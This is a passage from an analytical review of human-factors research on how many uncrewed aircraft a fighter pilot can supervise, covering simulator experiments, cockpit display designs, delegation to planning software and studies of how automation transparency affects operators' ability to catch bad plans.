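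The experiment measured the waiting times, but the capacities had to be calculated because every participant supervised exactly four UAVs. The simulation also ran several times faster than real time to fit a strike lasting hours into half an hour, so the UAVs needed help far more often than they would on a real strike of that kind. An air battle could be just as hectic, though.

The large share of unnoticed waiting also deserves some caution. Mitchell and colleagues put a delay in that category if it fit neither of the others, so it may include time when the operator knew about the problem and was still thinking. They also report a strong correlation (−0.89) between unnoticed waiting and the performance score, but a missed target counted against people in both, so the two were bound to be related. With only three people per version, one unusually good or bad operator could change the ranking.

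Mitchell and colleagues conclude that there will be a clear upper limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, however autonomous the vehicles are. That may be true, but an experiment with four UAVs can't establish it for every level of autonomy. The UAVs spent the least time waiting unnoticed with the most automated version, and better alarms might have reduced that time further.

The super active version was the best of the four designs by the fan-out formula. Its more worrying weakness was that the software fired unless the operator stopped it, so people could attack the wrong targets by doing nothing. Across all the versions, participants destroyed eight targets that a message had told them to leave alone, seven of them in the harder session. These errors seemed more common with the manual and super active versions, though eight is too few for a reliable comparison.

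Overloaded operators sometimes gave up on a UAV. One operator kept up with at least two UAVs but left another circling for more than seven minutes, so it missed its last three targets. Counting the UAVs assigned to this operator would have overstated how many the operator was supervising.

### One, three and five UAVs

Unlike the MIT experiment, a NASA experiment varied the number of UAVs. It used a ground station with a simulated aircraft similar to the MQ-9 Reaper. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) reports results from 15 pilots who each controlled one, three and five UAVs in separate 40-minute trials. The pilots sent the UAVs to circle over assigned places for a set time, steered them away from other air traffic and monitored camera images. They had no extra automation for managing several aircraft.

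| Average per trial | 1 UAV | 3 UAVs | 5 UAVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions completed, out of 18 | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Time a UAV circled beyond the assigned time | 16 s | 76 s | 211 s |
| Workload score | 32 | 66 | 76 |

Going from one UAV to three added about 3.2 missions per extra aircraft, while going from three to five added only 1.7. With five, each UAV circled for an average of three and a half minutes after it had finished, waiting for the operator to send it on. Olsen and Wood describe a similar pattern, in which performance rises with the number of robots until the operator's attention runs out, then levels off. Performance had not quite levelled off at five UAVs. For an air force that mainly wants missions completed, five was better than three, but one that couldn't risk leaving an aircraft circling over enemy territory would prefer three, or even one.

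Safety hardly suffered. The pilots were responsible for only three losses of safe separation in the experiment, none of them severe. Rorie and colleagues had expected more losses with additional UAVs, and were surprised by how well the traffic warning system worked. The warnings were spoken as well as displayed, which probably helped.

The experiment also helps check the assumed 10-second search. The pilots could focus on only one UAV at a time. When a traffic warning concerned another UAV, they took about 2 seconds longer to respond with three UAVs and 3 seconds longer with five. Adding 3 seconds instead of 10 to the interaction time in the earlier example raises the fan-out from 3.4 to 4.3. But the pilots could click a banner to switch to the UAV in trouble, and they already knew the problem was traffic. A pilot who has to work out why a UAV has stopped responding would surely need longer.

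Waiting for the pilot's attention delayed responses more than switching between UAVs did. When two UAVs had traffic conflicts at once, pilots took about 17 seconds to respond for the UAV they were focused on and 28 to 30 seconds for the other. A larger map would probably do little to shorten this 11-to-13-second delay.

### Adding a cockpit

US Army crews already control UAVs from the AH-64E Apache attack helicopter, where the co-pilot/gunner can manage one UAV. In *Removing the bottleneck*, Alicia, Taylor and colleagues (2018) expected that managing several in the same way would overwhelm the co-pilot/gunner, so they developed a cockpit system with more autonomy. It had touchscreens, software that helped to recognise targets, and a way to delegate whole tasks to the UAVs.

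Sixteen Army aviators with UAV experience tried delegating tasks in a helicopter simulator that did not move. In a second phase, the researchers improved the delegation and added an aid that tracked the aviators' gaze and gave them feedback about their attention. The researchers conclude that one crew member can manage at least three UAVs on complex missions. Delegation made the aviators more efficient at some tasks but not all.

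This result was measured with experienced users, and "at least three" means the limit may be higher. But the person managing the UAVs was not the one flying. A co-pilot/gunner has other duties, such as weapons, but can probably spare a larger share of their time, *α*, than the pilot of a single-seat fighter. If *α* is 0.8 for the gunner and 0.5 for the fighter pilot, three UAVs for the gunner correspond to 1.9 for the pilot. Both fractions are guesses, but it is hard to dispute that the pilot's number should be lower.

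US Air Force research matches the fighter more closely. Nine former military pilots flew a simulated fighter and commanded three UAVs against four enemy aircraft in ten-minute battles. *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) used video of those battles to build a computer model of the pilot's workload. The modeling tool, IMPRINT (Improved Performance Research Integration Tool), adds up the visual, auditory, cognitive and physical demands of everything the pilot is doing at a given moment. A score above 60 means the pilot probably has more to do than they can do well.

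Over 30 simulated battles, average workload was 25% higher with the UAVs than without them, at 42.3 compared with 33.8. Both averages are well below 60. In the example battle that Andrews and colleagues describe, however, workload with the three UAVs went above 60 twice, each time when a radio message arrived, because the UAVs had left the simulated pilot too little spare capacity for the call. At the first peak, of 61, the pilot was also scanning the surroundings, checking whether a target had been destroyed and navigating. Without UAVs, the highest score was 47.

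The model pilots also fought better with the UAVs. An average of 1.6 of the four enemies survived, compared with 3.8 when the pilot fought alone. Three extra armed aircraft ought to help against four opponents, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the pilot supervised them. A comparison with three crewed wingmen would have been more informative.

The thesis behind this work, *Human Performance Modeling* (Andrews, 2020), concludes that a pilot could command up to three UAVs with acceptable workload, using a mixture of detailed and high-level commands. Three was the largest number in the underlying experiment, not the point at which pilots began to fail. The model doesn't include display area as an input, so it can't show whether a different screen would have lowered the workload peaks. Badly timed radio messages in the model are another reason not to base the number of UAVs on average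 workload.

The evidence is a mixture of measurements and models:

| Work | UAVs | Supervisor's own aircraft | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 4 | None | Measured performance and waiting |
| Cummings and Mitchell | Calculated | None | Model using measured waiting times |
| Rorie and colleagues | 1, 3 and 5 | None | Measured performance |
| Alicia and colleagues | At least 3 | Helicopter, as co-pilot/gunner | Measured in a simulator |
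| Andrews and colleagues | 3 | Fighter | Model built from recordings of nine pilots |

The Navy aviators in the formation-flying study supervised six UAVs from a fighter simulator, but only for five minutes, and their own flying got noticeably worse.

### The ratios that air forces and industry propose

Public proposals go well beyond three. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Air Force leaders had suggested two to five UAVs per fighter since 2022, and two seemed the most likely. In January 2025, Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, then the service's director of force design, said the ratio could be larger than they had thought. Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, said the same day, "We can already control out of an F-35 up to eight autonomous drones". A 2022 paper from the Mitchell Institute, an aerospace think tank, recommended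 six or seven.

| Proposal | Published support |
|---|---|
| Two to five (Air Force leaders) | Planning figures, with no test results attached |
| More than expected (Kunkel) | Unspecified "testing and simulations" |
| Six or seven (Mitchell Institute) | A recommendation on how to equip the force |
| Eight (Taiclet) | A demonstration to the Secretary of the Air Force, with no pilot data |

Kunkel said the exact number was classified, so the Air Force may have better evidence than it has released. Outsiders can't check the claim without knowing what the pilots were doing, how often they made mistakes and how much of the flying they did themselves. Taiclet's explanation concerned the F-35's computing power, data storage and connections, which determine whether the aircraft can exchange data with eight UAVs. But a pilot also has to keep track of what all eight are doing.

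Kunkel also claimed that larger groups don't require very advanced software. The Air Force had expected to need a great deal of autonomy and complex algorithms, but found that simple autonomy with "a little bit of AI sprinkled in" reduced pilots' workload enough. This is plausible for some jobs. A UAV with basic software could have a long neglect time if it only had to follow the fighter and carry extra missiles, but probably not if it had to find mobile missile launchers in bad weather.

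Rearranging the formula for *N* gives the neglect time that each ratio would require:

*NT* = *IT*(*N*/*α* − 1)

For a pilot who can spare half their time, the results are:

| UAVs per fighter | Neglect time needed, *IT* = 15 s | Neglect time needed, *IT* = 25 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 s | 75 s |
| 5 | 2 min 15 s | 3 min 45 s |
| 8 | 3 min 45 s | 6 min 15 s |

Eight UAVs that can each be trusted for six minutes at a time seem realistic on patrol or on the way to a battle. Six minutes is a very long time during a battle, however, since the Air Force simulation allowed ten minutes for the whole fight. These are also minimum values, because the formula ignores queues.

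Simulator studies give reasonable support for one pilot supervising two or three UAVs, provided the UAVs can carry out whole tasks. One person on the ground can supervise five, but this wastes a lot of aircraft time. The public case for eight so far rests on assertions, and supervising that many probably requires that most of them need very little attention at any one moment.

Flight tests are at a much earlier stage. The F-22 pilot who directed a Fury in October 2026 controlled only that one UAV, and D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, describes the test as the first of its kind. Two months later, Cropsey was still warning about cognitive load, nearly two years after Kunkel said that pilots' workload had come down. Trevithick reports that the Air Force has significant work to do on the problem before it can put any CCA into operational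 service.

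## Supervising plans and teams instead of single aircraft

A pilot who deals with eight UAVs one by one needs each to work unaided for roughly four to six minutes at a time, by the earlier estimate. The pilot could instead supervise the plan that all eight are following and look at a single UAV only when the plan is at risk. This would undermine the second premise of the argument from display area, that each added UAV adds information the pilot needs. If software can condense the state of eight UAVs into a few judgements about the mission, a ninth adds little more than a symbol to the map.

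Two German groups have designed fighter cockpits around this idea. The German Aerospace Center has focused on what the pilot sees, while the University of the Bundeswehr Munich has focused on how the pilot gives orders.

### From mission success down to the engine

The German Aerospace Center's display relies on planning software to gather information and compute plans for all the aircraft. The UAVs carry out these plans largely by themselves. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, watches progress and chooses when there is more than one plan. Ernst and colleagues compare this choice with Google Maps, which usually proposes three routes and describes each by its duration, distance and fuel efficiency, though a mission plan has many more properties.

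To put those properties in order, the team used an abstraction hierarchy, a method that Rasmussen proposed in 1986. It describes a system at several levels, with its purpose at the top and its physical parts at the bottom. Moving down a level explains how the system achieves something, and moving up explains why it matters. Together with military pilots, the team arrived at five levels:

| Level | Contents | On the display |
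|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expected success of the mission | Always |
| 2 | Compliance with the mission objectives, and level of risk | Always |
| 3 | Tasking, timing and resource efficiency; risk to the pilot's own aircraft, to the UAVs and to other friendly forces, and risk of a mishap | Always |
| 4 | Physical functions, such as flight and weapon performance | On request |
| 5 | Physical elements, such as the state of the engine and hydraulics | On request |

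If a UAV's hydraulics fail (level 5), it can no longer manoeuvre well (level 4), so it will reach its target late and be easier to shoot down (level 3). Compliance with the objectives falls and risk rises (level 2), which lowers the mission's expected success (level 1). The pilot sees the top three levels change and can then look for the cause.

The first two levels appear as bars with percentages and the third as icons. A light grey icon means the status is normal, yellow means a moderate deviation and red a significant one. Clicking an icon opens the lower levels in a separate panel. The timing icon, for example, opens a timeline of every UAV's tasks.

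The top three levels contain one, two and seven values respectively, and the total stays at ten whether there are eight UAVs or twenty. The earlier list of items for each UAV would come to 64 items for eight UAVs, and much of it, such as weapons, sensors and health, belongs to levels 4 and 5 here. In the formula *A*/*a*, the area *a* that each UAV needs shrinks to that of a symbol and a route on the map. The summary takes up a fixed area however many UAVs there are.

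### Showing everything or only the faults

Ernst and colleagues describe their design as a blend of two older approaches. One is ecological interface design, which keeps every level of the hierarchy in view. An operator who can always see how the parts serve the purpose is more likely to understand a fault that nobody anticipated, but the display needs a lot of room.

The other is the dark display, which shows only deviations from normal. If each of the 64 items is abnormal 5% of the time, a dark display shows about three of them on average. However, deviations in combat tend to arrive together, because a single enemy radar may endanger five UAVs and delay three others. A dark display therefore saves the most space in quiet periods, when the pilot has time to read more, and the least when the pilot is busiest.

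The German design keeps its ten values visible even when nothing is wrong, and uses colour to highlight deviations. Below the third level, though, it works much like a dark display with filtered alerts, because a fault in one UAV changes the summary only if the software classifies it as affecting the tasks, timing, resources or risk.

That filter can hide the loss of a reserve. Suppose a plan needs one working jammer and has two, each with an independent 10% chance of failing. The chance of losing both is 1%. If one fails early, the chance of having no jamming rises tenfold to 10%, but the chance that jamming works drops only from 99% to 90%, which might not be enough to turn an icon yellow. A pilot would surely want to know about the increased risk before sending the remaining jammer closer to the enemy.

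Some evidence from simpler settings supports this approach. The German Aerospace Center first developed it for monitoring the state of drones and tested it with airline and drone pilots in simulations that did not involve combat. The pilots identified abnormal states accurately and found the displays clear and well organised.

### Eight UAVs and a newly detected missile site

Ernst and colleagues illustrate the display with a strike on an airfield by eight UAVs. When a surface-to-air missile system appears near the runway, the expected success of the current plan falls, and the icons for tasking and for risk to the UAVs turn red. The software proposes two new plans, A and B, and shows their bars and icons next to those of the current plan. The pilot can put both new plans on the map, A in blue and B in brown, to see which UAV would attack which target. A panel compares when each task would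 take place.

With three plans side by side, the pilot has 30 values to compare, about as many as in four of the earlier status blocks. The map also gets busier, because eight UAVs with two possible plans can have up to 16 routes. With eight targets, the software would already have narrowed the 40,320 assignments calculated earlier to two.

Software perhaps shouldn't make the remaining choice alone. One plan might achieve more of the objectives but lose more UAVs, and the pilot has to decide whether the airfield is worth the extra losses. Knowing the oil pressure of all eight UAVs would not help with this kind of decision, so the objection to the second premise is strong here.

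The bar display is less useful if the pilot wants to change a plan. If plan A looks right except that it sends the only UAV with a working camera past the missile site, the pilot has to know which UAV that is. The bars don't show this, so the pilot needs the map and at least one page of details.

### What a single success figure hides

In another example, the current plan has an expected success rate of 40%, compliance of 60% and risk of 80%. The icons show significant problems with tasking and risk to the UAVs, and a moderate problem with resource efficiency.

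Ernst and colleagues describe the top figure as the sum of the two below it, but 60 and 80 add up to 140. An average works if risk counts against the plan. A risk of 80% leaves 20% on the good side, and the mean of 60 and 20 is 40. With *C* for compliance and *R* for risk, both in per cent, the success figure would be

*S* = (*C* + 100 − *R*)/2

This formula is inferred from a single example and may be wrong. Other rules fit the same three numbers, and the numbers may only be placeholders in a mock-up. But the example shows what can go wrong when a display lets low risk make up for poor results. Under this formula, every plan with a risk 20 points higher than its compliance has the same success figure:

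| Plan | Compliance | Risk | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published example | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| More cautious | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| All-out attack | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| Almost no attack | 0% | 20% | 40% |

The last plan meets none of its objectives and still scores 40%. The score is an average, not a probability, so a pilot who read it as the odds of success would be badly misled. If success required the aircraft both to meet the objectives and to survive, with independent chances of 60% and 20%, the probability of success would be 12%.

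The German display avoids most of this problem by always showing compliance and risk under the success figure. A pilot in a hurry may still read only the top bar. A designer could remove that bar and lose very little, since the remaining two are almost as quick to read as one.

Averaging can also hide differences between UAVs. An expected loss of one aircraft out of eight might mean that each has a 12.5% chance of being shot down, or that seven are safe and one will almost certainly be lost. In the second case, the pilot might save that aircraft by changing one order. A risk icon based on the average would look the same in both cases. An icon based on the UAV in most danger would show the difference, but it would often be red, because one reason to use UAVs is to give them the dangerous jobs.

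### What pilots wanted to change

Pilots in Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues' workshop liked the overall layout and understood the icons and bars, but complained about too much risk detail. Four of the seven icons on the third level concern risk, so the designers apparently considered some information essential that the pilots thought they could do without.

The pilots wanted more information on the map. They suggested that some of it always be shown and that the pilot be able to add the rest in layers and switch to other map types, such as an aviation map. They also disliked the text-based task schedule and preferred a schematic version on a map. They seem to have wanted a simpler summary but a more detailed map, which saves less screen space than one would expect from the ten values.

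They also wanted to give orders at the level of the plan, such as adding a no-fly zone or requiring half the UAVs to stay within a certain distance of the fighter. When adjusting a plan, they preferred to change the acceptable risk or prioritize tasking over timing, within the commander's intent. A plan-level order takes the pilot no longer with eight UAVs than with four, whereas giving each UAV its own order takes twice as long.

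All this evidence is opinion about a mock-up, and neither paper reports a trial of whether pilots notice problems sooner, choose better plans or manage more UAVs with the display. The researchers intend to revise the display and test it in a realistic flight simulator. The airfield example shows that a summary of an eight-UAV mission can fit on a display, but it does not show that a pilot can supervise such a mission. In the example mission that Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues use to explain the planning software, each fighter has four UAVs.

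### Giving orders to a UAV, a team or a swarm

The Munich group has tested its ideas with pilots in a simulator. In *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation* (2021), Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte describe a cockpit in which the pilot can choose a different delegation level for each task. A program called the planning agent keeps a timeline with one row per aircraft. The pilot creates a task, such as photographing a radar site, and decides how much of the scheduling to leave to the agent:

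| Delegation level | What the pilot specifies | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The task | Which aircraft does it, and when |
| UAV | The task and the UAV | Where it goes in that UAV's task list |
| Position in the task list | The UAV and the order of its tasks | Exact times |
| Fixed time | The UAV and the start time | How to fit other tasks around it |
| Swarm | A task for the whole swarm | What each member does |

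If the pilot puts a new task ahead of UAV 2's next scheduled task, the agent also delays the scheduled task. If UAV 3 is waiting for the result of that delayed task, the agent delays UAV 3 as well. Without the agent, the pilot has to spot these connections and correct the times by hand.

When a job needs several aircraft, the pilot can give it to the agent as a single team task, which the agent splits into individual tasks and distributes among the aircraft. For example, one UAV might find a target, another attack it and a third check the damage.

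A swarm may consist of more than ten simple vehicles that react to one another. The pilot gives the swarm a task, and software called the swarm avatar translates it into settings for the whole group. Heilemann and colleagues cite earlier research in which swarms performed much worse when people intervened in them directly. A swarm takes up one row on the timeline regardless of its size, so the second premise is false for swarms. The drawback is that the pilot can't use the swarm's members individually.

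### The planning agent against planning by hand

Eight experienced German Air Force aircrew took part in the experiments, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. One of the Tornado crew was a weapon systems officer, who sits behind the pilot. In the first experiment, each flew four missions in a fast-jet simulator with three UAVs. They used the agent in two missions and planned by hand in the other two. They had to find, attack and check a series of targets, and unexpected missile sites appeared along the way.

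Delegating a task took 0.9 seconds less on average with the agent (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 1.62 seconds). This average excludes delegations that took longer than 20 seconds, most of which were planned by hand. These long delegations occurred mainly when other tasks depended on the new one, which is where the agent should help most, so 0.9 seconds probably understates the benefit. The interval is also too narrow, because the calculation treats more than 400 delegations by eight people as independent.

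Saving 0.9 seconds hardly affects how many UAVs a pilot can supervise. In the earlier example, a pilot with half their time free could supervise 2.5 UAVs that each needed 15 seconds of attention. Cutting the 15 seconds to 14.1 raises this to 2.6.

Team tasks made more difference. Pilots organised a job for several aircraft an average of 9.5 seconds faster with a team task than by delegating each part separately. If that saving is spread over three UAVs, each needs about 3 seconds less attention, and the pilot's limit rises from 2.5 UAVs to 3.0. This estimate favours the agent because it assumes every order goes to the whole team.

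Participants took about 180 seconds to find and correct a planning error when planning by hand and about 20 seconds with the agent. There were only five errors, three by hand and two with the agent, so one very slow correction could account for much of the gap. It is still plausible that the agent made correction faster, because it warned of a conflict as soon as one arose. The Munich group later developed this idea into an assistant that criticises the pilot's orders.

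For single tasks, most participants preferred to specify the position in a UAV's task list, although they could have left the whole decision to the agent. Heilemann and colleagues take this to suggest that they were not overloaded. The participants may also have had a clear tactical order in mind, or have found it just as easy to tap a slot on the timeline. Habits differed a good deal, and some participants usually named the UAV and let the agent choose the slot.

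In jobs that needed several aircraft, participants used team tasks 81% of the time. The agent distributed 105 individual tasks this way, and participants later moved only nine. The agent had given all nine to the pilot's own fighter rather than to a UAV, and the pilot didn't want them.

The agent's choices may have been almost always good, or participants may just as well have checked only the row that affected them personally. The researchers had not built deliberate failures into the agent or the UAVs, so a pilot who checked every allocation would have produced the same result as one who checked none. They recommend including such failures in future studies.

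### Full missions with little flying to do

In the second experiment, the same eight people flew six missions from takeoff to landing, at three levels of difficulty. The number of UAVs varied, and some missions included swarms. Everyone managed to operate the system and deal with the main targets, and nobody reported feeling overwhelmed. Swarms made little difference to the effort of delegating and monitoring, which suggests that effort depends more on how many units the pilot addresses than on how many aircraft are in the air.

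However, the simulator made flying the fighter easy. The researchers had automated much of the work with the radar and other systems and given the autopilot extra functions, because they expect future fighters to work this way. Participants flew on autopilot more than 70% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that, with this much automation, managing the UAVs was in most situations about as complex as it would be from a ground control station.

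By the earlier formula, someone who can spare 90% of their time can supervise 1.8 times as many UAVs as someone who can spare half. The experiment's results may therefore be realistic for a highly automated future fighter, but they are probably too optimistic for the F-22.

Participants trusted the UAVs and monitored the UAVs' tasks only minimally. They still spent much of their time on tactical assessment, which included following what the UAVs and the enemy were doing. They seem to have cared more about how the battle was developing than about whether each UAV was doing its job.

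Heilemann and colleagues found that delegation could still take too long when time was short. In a brief summary of the Munich work, *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of a Manned-Unmanned Teaming Concept* (2020), Schwerd and Schulte report that pilots chose a high level of automation in urgent situations and used low-level control to improve the software's solutions. A cockpit offering only one of these levels would therefore have suited them for only part of a mission.

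### When pilots could command only the team

The Munich group had already built a cockpit with only the highest level. In *Kooperative Führung mehrerer unbemannter Luftfahrzeuge aus einem einsitzigen Kampfflugzeug* (2015), Gangl describes trials with six German Air Force pilots who were also qualified UAV operators. Each flew five missions in a single-seat fighter simulator with three UAVs. The pilot assigned the mission and the division of roles to the UAVs as a group and could not give orders to an individual UAV. The UAVs divided the tasks among themselves, which included suppressing missile sites, finding the target and marking it with a laser for the pilot's bomb.

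The pilots completed 26 of the 30 missions, and a software crash caused the four failures. None of the pilots felt unduly strained. During long stretches of the flight, some were visibly bored and began to play with the UAV displays.

Looking back, Heilemann and colleagues say that this kind of team tasking compromised awareness and control and led to complacency. Gangl's results support the point about control. Pilots criticised the team-level commands as rigid and wanted to give specific tasks to individual UAVs when a mission didn't go as they had imagined or a software fault held it up. They also preferred seeing one UAV's task list at a time to seeing the team's combined list, although they could not command UAVs individually.

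The evidence on awareness is less clear. Gangl paused the simulation and asked pilots to mark aircraft, missile sites and other objects on a nearly blank map and to answer questions about the situation. The best and worst scores in a mission differed by an average of 47 percentage points. No pilot flew the same missions while controlling UAVs individually, so the trials can't show that team orders lowered awareness. The pilots rated their own understanding of the situation as fairly good.

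Poor recall also did not stop them from succeeding. In the two missions that all six completed, their scores for marking positions ranged from 26% to 83%. They had a map during the flight, so they could look up what they had forgotten, much like the helicopter pilots in the Munich gaze experiment.

Taking information away had a clearer effect. An assistant program calculated where the fighter should be at each moment to fit in with the UAVs. In the three missions with both the UAVs on the map and a timeline of everyone's tasks, pilots averaged about 12 seconds from that position. Without the UAVs on the map, the average was 28 seconds. Without the timeline, it was 135 seconds, and pilots spent longer over enemy territory. One pilot said that watching the UAVs constantly was the only way to make up for the missing timeline.

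The missions differed, and every pilot flew them in the same order, so the exact figures may be unreliable. But the gap is large, and pilots would plausibly find it hard to arrive on time if they don't know when the UAVs will be ready. For this job, one timeline for the whole team was more useful than the position of each UAV.

Gaze recordings alone would have suggested the opposite. On the way to the target, the map took up about 65% of the time the pilots spent looking at the cockpit displays and the timeline about 20%, so a designer who ranked displays by viewing time might have removed the timeline first.

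### Room for the UAV in trouble

Even with control over individual UAVs, pilots can misjudge how the system will respond. In *Assistierte auftragsbasierte Führung von unbemannten Luftfahrzeugen aus dem Kampfflugzeugcockpit* (2025), Dudek describes a later Munich study in which ten fighter pilots used three UAVs to attack two ballistic missile launchers and then support ground troops. Afterwards, the researcher reviewed a video of the mission with each pilot and asked why they had or had not used particular functions. Pilots had used a function correctly in 178 cases and wrongly in 39. In another 22 cases they had not used a function that would have helped, and in two they had used one for something other than its purpose.

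About a quarter of the cases therefore fell into one of the problem categories. This figure isn't an error rate for orders, because the discussion covered selected moments and the researcher judged what counted as correct. Many of the problems arose because the system didn't behave as the pilot expected. To correct such a misunderstanding, the pilot has to see what a particular UAV is about to do with its order, which a summary of mission success doesn't show.

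The second premise therefore needs rewording. Pilots need the details of a UAV while they are dealing with that UAV, and for the rest of the time its place on the map and in the plan may be enough. If *P* is the area of the plan summary, *M* the area of the map and *d* the area for one UAV's details, a pilot inspecting *k* UAVs at once needs

*P* + *M* + *kd*

The display space needed for details depends on how many UAVs need inspecting at once, rather than on the total. Suppose each of eight UAVs needs inspecting 10% of the time, independently of the others. Then none needs it 43% of the time, one does 38% of the time, and two do 15% of the time. Three or more need inspecting only 4% of the time, so space for two sets of details would nearly always be enough.

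The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that UAVs run into trouble independently. A new missile site can put five UAVs in trouble within seconds, and a jammer can cut several data links at once. Even if the display had room for five sets of details, the pilot would have no time to read them. The pilot would have to accept one of the software's new plans, or order all the UAVs to withdraw and sort out the details afterwards.

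## What a pilot must see to catch the automation's mistakes

A pilot can reasonably accept one of the software's plans without inspecting the details only if the plan is sound or the pilot would notice that it wasn't. Suppose the planning software never received a report of a missile site and has routed three UAVs over it. The same software calculates the risk, so the risk bar stays low and its icon stays light grey. A pilot who heard about the site on the radio could catch the mistake, but only by seeing which sites the software had taken into account.

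Relying too heavily on automation leads to two kinds of error, according to *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014). A pilot may miss a problem because the software raised no alert, or may follow the software's advice despite signs that it is wrong. Automation bias can produce either error. Pilots can also reject good advice, so a display that only made them more suspicious would not help much.

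### Action, reasoning and outcome

Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an automated agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. The examples below are invented.

| Level | What the display adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed action | UAV 3 strikes launcher north |
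| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Only UAV with bombs in range |
| 3 | Projected outcome | Hit 6 min, UAV loss 1 in 10 |
| 3, continued | Uncertainty about the outcome | Target seen by radar 4 min ago |

A display can show a lot of data without being transparent. A page of engine temperature, fuel flow and radio settings for UAV 3 would not explain why the software chose that aircraft. Chan (2017), in *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, says the aim is to give operators enough information to follow the agent's actions without overloading them, not to show everything about how it works.

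Adding the right information can speed people up. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, had students choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot the vehicle. One group saw bar graphs of the software's final scores. Another group also saw how the software had calculated each score, with a symbol for every factor it had considered, such as traffic. This second group took an average of 15.7 seconds over correct decisions, compared with 19.9 for the first group, and reported less workload. With the symbols, they probably didn't have to reconstruct the calculation themselves.

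Chen and colleagues point out that good display transparency should make the operator trust unreliable software less.

They also suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. The German Aerospace Center's display comes close to this, because it keeps the routes and the expected success in view and puts most of the explanation behind a click. Nobody had tested the suggestion when Bhaskara (2017) reviewed the research in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*. The experiments had mostly added the reasoning first, and the reasoning seemed to be what helped people catch mistakes.

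### How often people caught a bad plan

The clearest numbers come from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended plan A and offered plan B as a second choice. Participants did eight missions at each of three transparency levels, and plan A was wrong in three of the eight at each level.

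The lowest level showed only the plan. The middle level added text and a graphic explaining how factors such as speed, coverage and the vehicles' capabilities influenced the choice. The highest level also showed what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect speed.

| Display | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Share of accepted plans that were bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | About 76% | About 55% | 26% |
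| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 19% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 11% |

Bhaskara gives the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays. The rates for the plan alone follow from the reported improvements of 11 and 12 points. The last column is calculated. If a share *q* of the plans is bad, and people accept a share *h* of the good plans and reject a share *r* of the bad ones, the share of accepted plans that are bad is

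*q*(1 − *r*) / [*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*h*]

Someone who accepted every plan would end up with 37.5% bad plans (*q* = 3/8). Participants who saw only the plan did somewhat better, and the fullest display cut their share of bad plans by more than half. They accepted more good plans and fewer bad ones, so they hadn't simply become more willing to accept plans. The fuller displays made no measurable difference to response time or workload.

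The result depends on where the mistakes came from. The software was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received messages of this kind before each mission, so they could check the software's reasons against what they already knew. A pilot whose only source is the planning software has nothing to check those reasons against, however clearly the software presents them.

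The software was also wrong far more often than any air force would accept. If only one plan in 100 were bad, a pilot who behaved like the participants with the fullest display would reject about 13 good plans for every bad one caught. A real pilot would soon learn to reject fewer plans, and so would probably catch fewer bad ones.

Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with three displays that all included the reasoning. Bhaskara reports that participants accepted good plans least often when they saw the reasoning alone and most often when they also saw the projected outcome and the uncertainty. But Stowers and colleagues did not report whether the difference was statistically significant, or how often participants rejected bad plans. Participants rated the display with all three kinds of information least usable.

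In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, software recommended route changes for a convoy, and people accepted fewer bad recommendations when it gave a reason, such as dense fog. That benefit largely disappeared when the software also showed how old the fog report was. The age of a report matters in combat, but participants may not have known what to conclude from a report that was an hour old. A pilot might find "launcher may have moved" more useful than "target seen by radar 4 min ago".

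### When explanations make people agree more

Later experiments give more reason to worry about automation bias. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments in which people chose between two uncrewed vehicles with the help of software that was sometimes wrong. With more transparency, people accepted good advice more often, decided faster and reported less workload. But they did not get better at rejecting bad advice, and they became more biased towards agreeing with the software.

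A detailed explanation may encourage this bias, because it can look thorough even when the software has left something out. In Tatasciore and colleagues' task, the software sometimes missed a factor such as rain. The rain symbol then appeared on the map but not on the graph explaining the score, so people could catch the mistake only by comparing the two.

That was arguably a harder check than the one in Mercado's experiment, where participants had read the relevant message beforehand. This difference might explain why transparency helped people reject bad plans in one case but not the other, although the tasks differed in many other ways.

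Showing the pilot how confident the software is may not help much. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, published in 2024, found that confidence information did not improve accuracy. A note that fog may slow the UAV gives the pilot something specific to check, which a confidence figure does not.

Some experiments found no clear benefit. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 students monitored a ground robot using one of three displays. Adding reasoning and projections to the display made no significant difference to their situation awareness or workload. With about 15 people per display, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

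The most discouraging finding for a fighter pilot, which Tatasciore and colleagues note from earlier work, is that transparency did not make up for the accuracy lost to time pressure or other simultaneous tasks. A pilot choosing between strike plans in combat will usually face both. Not all the evidence comes from desk-based tasks, though. A 2022 review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reports some evidence that transparency reduced the time needed to evaluate plans in a joint helicopter and UAV mission.

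### Leaving the explanation behind a click

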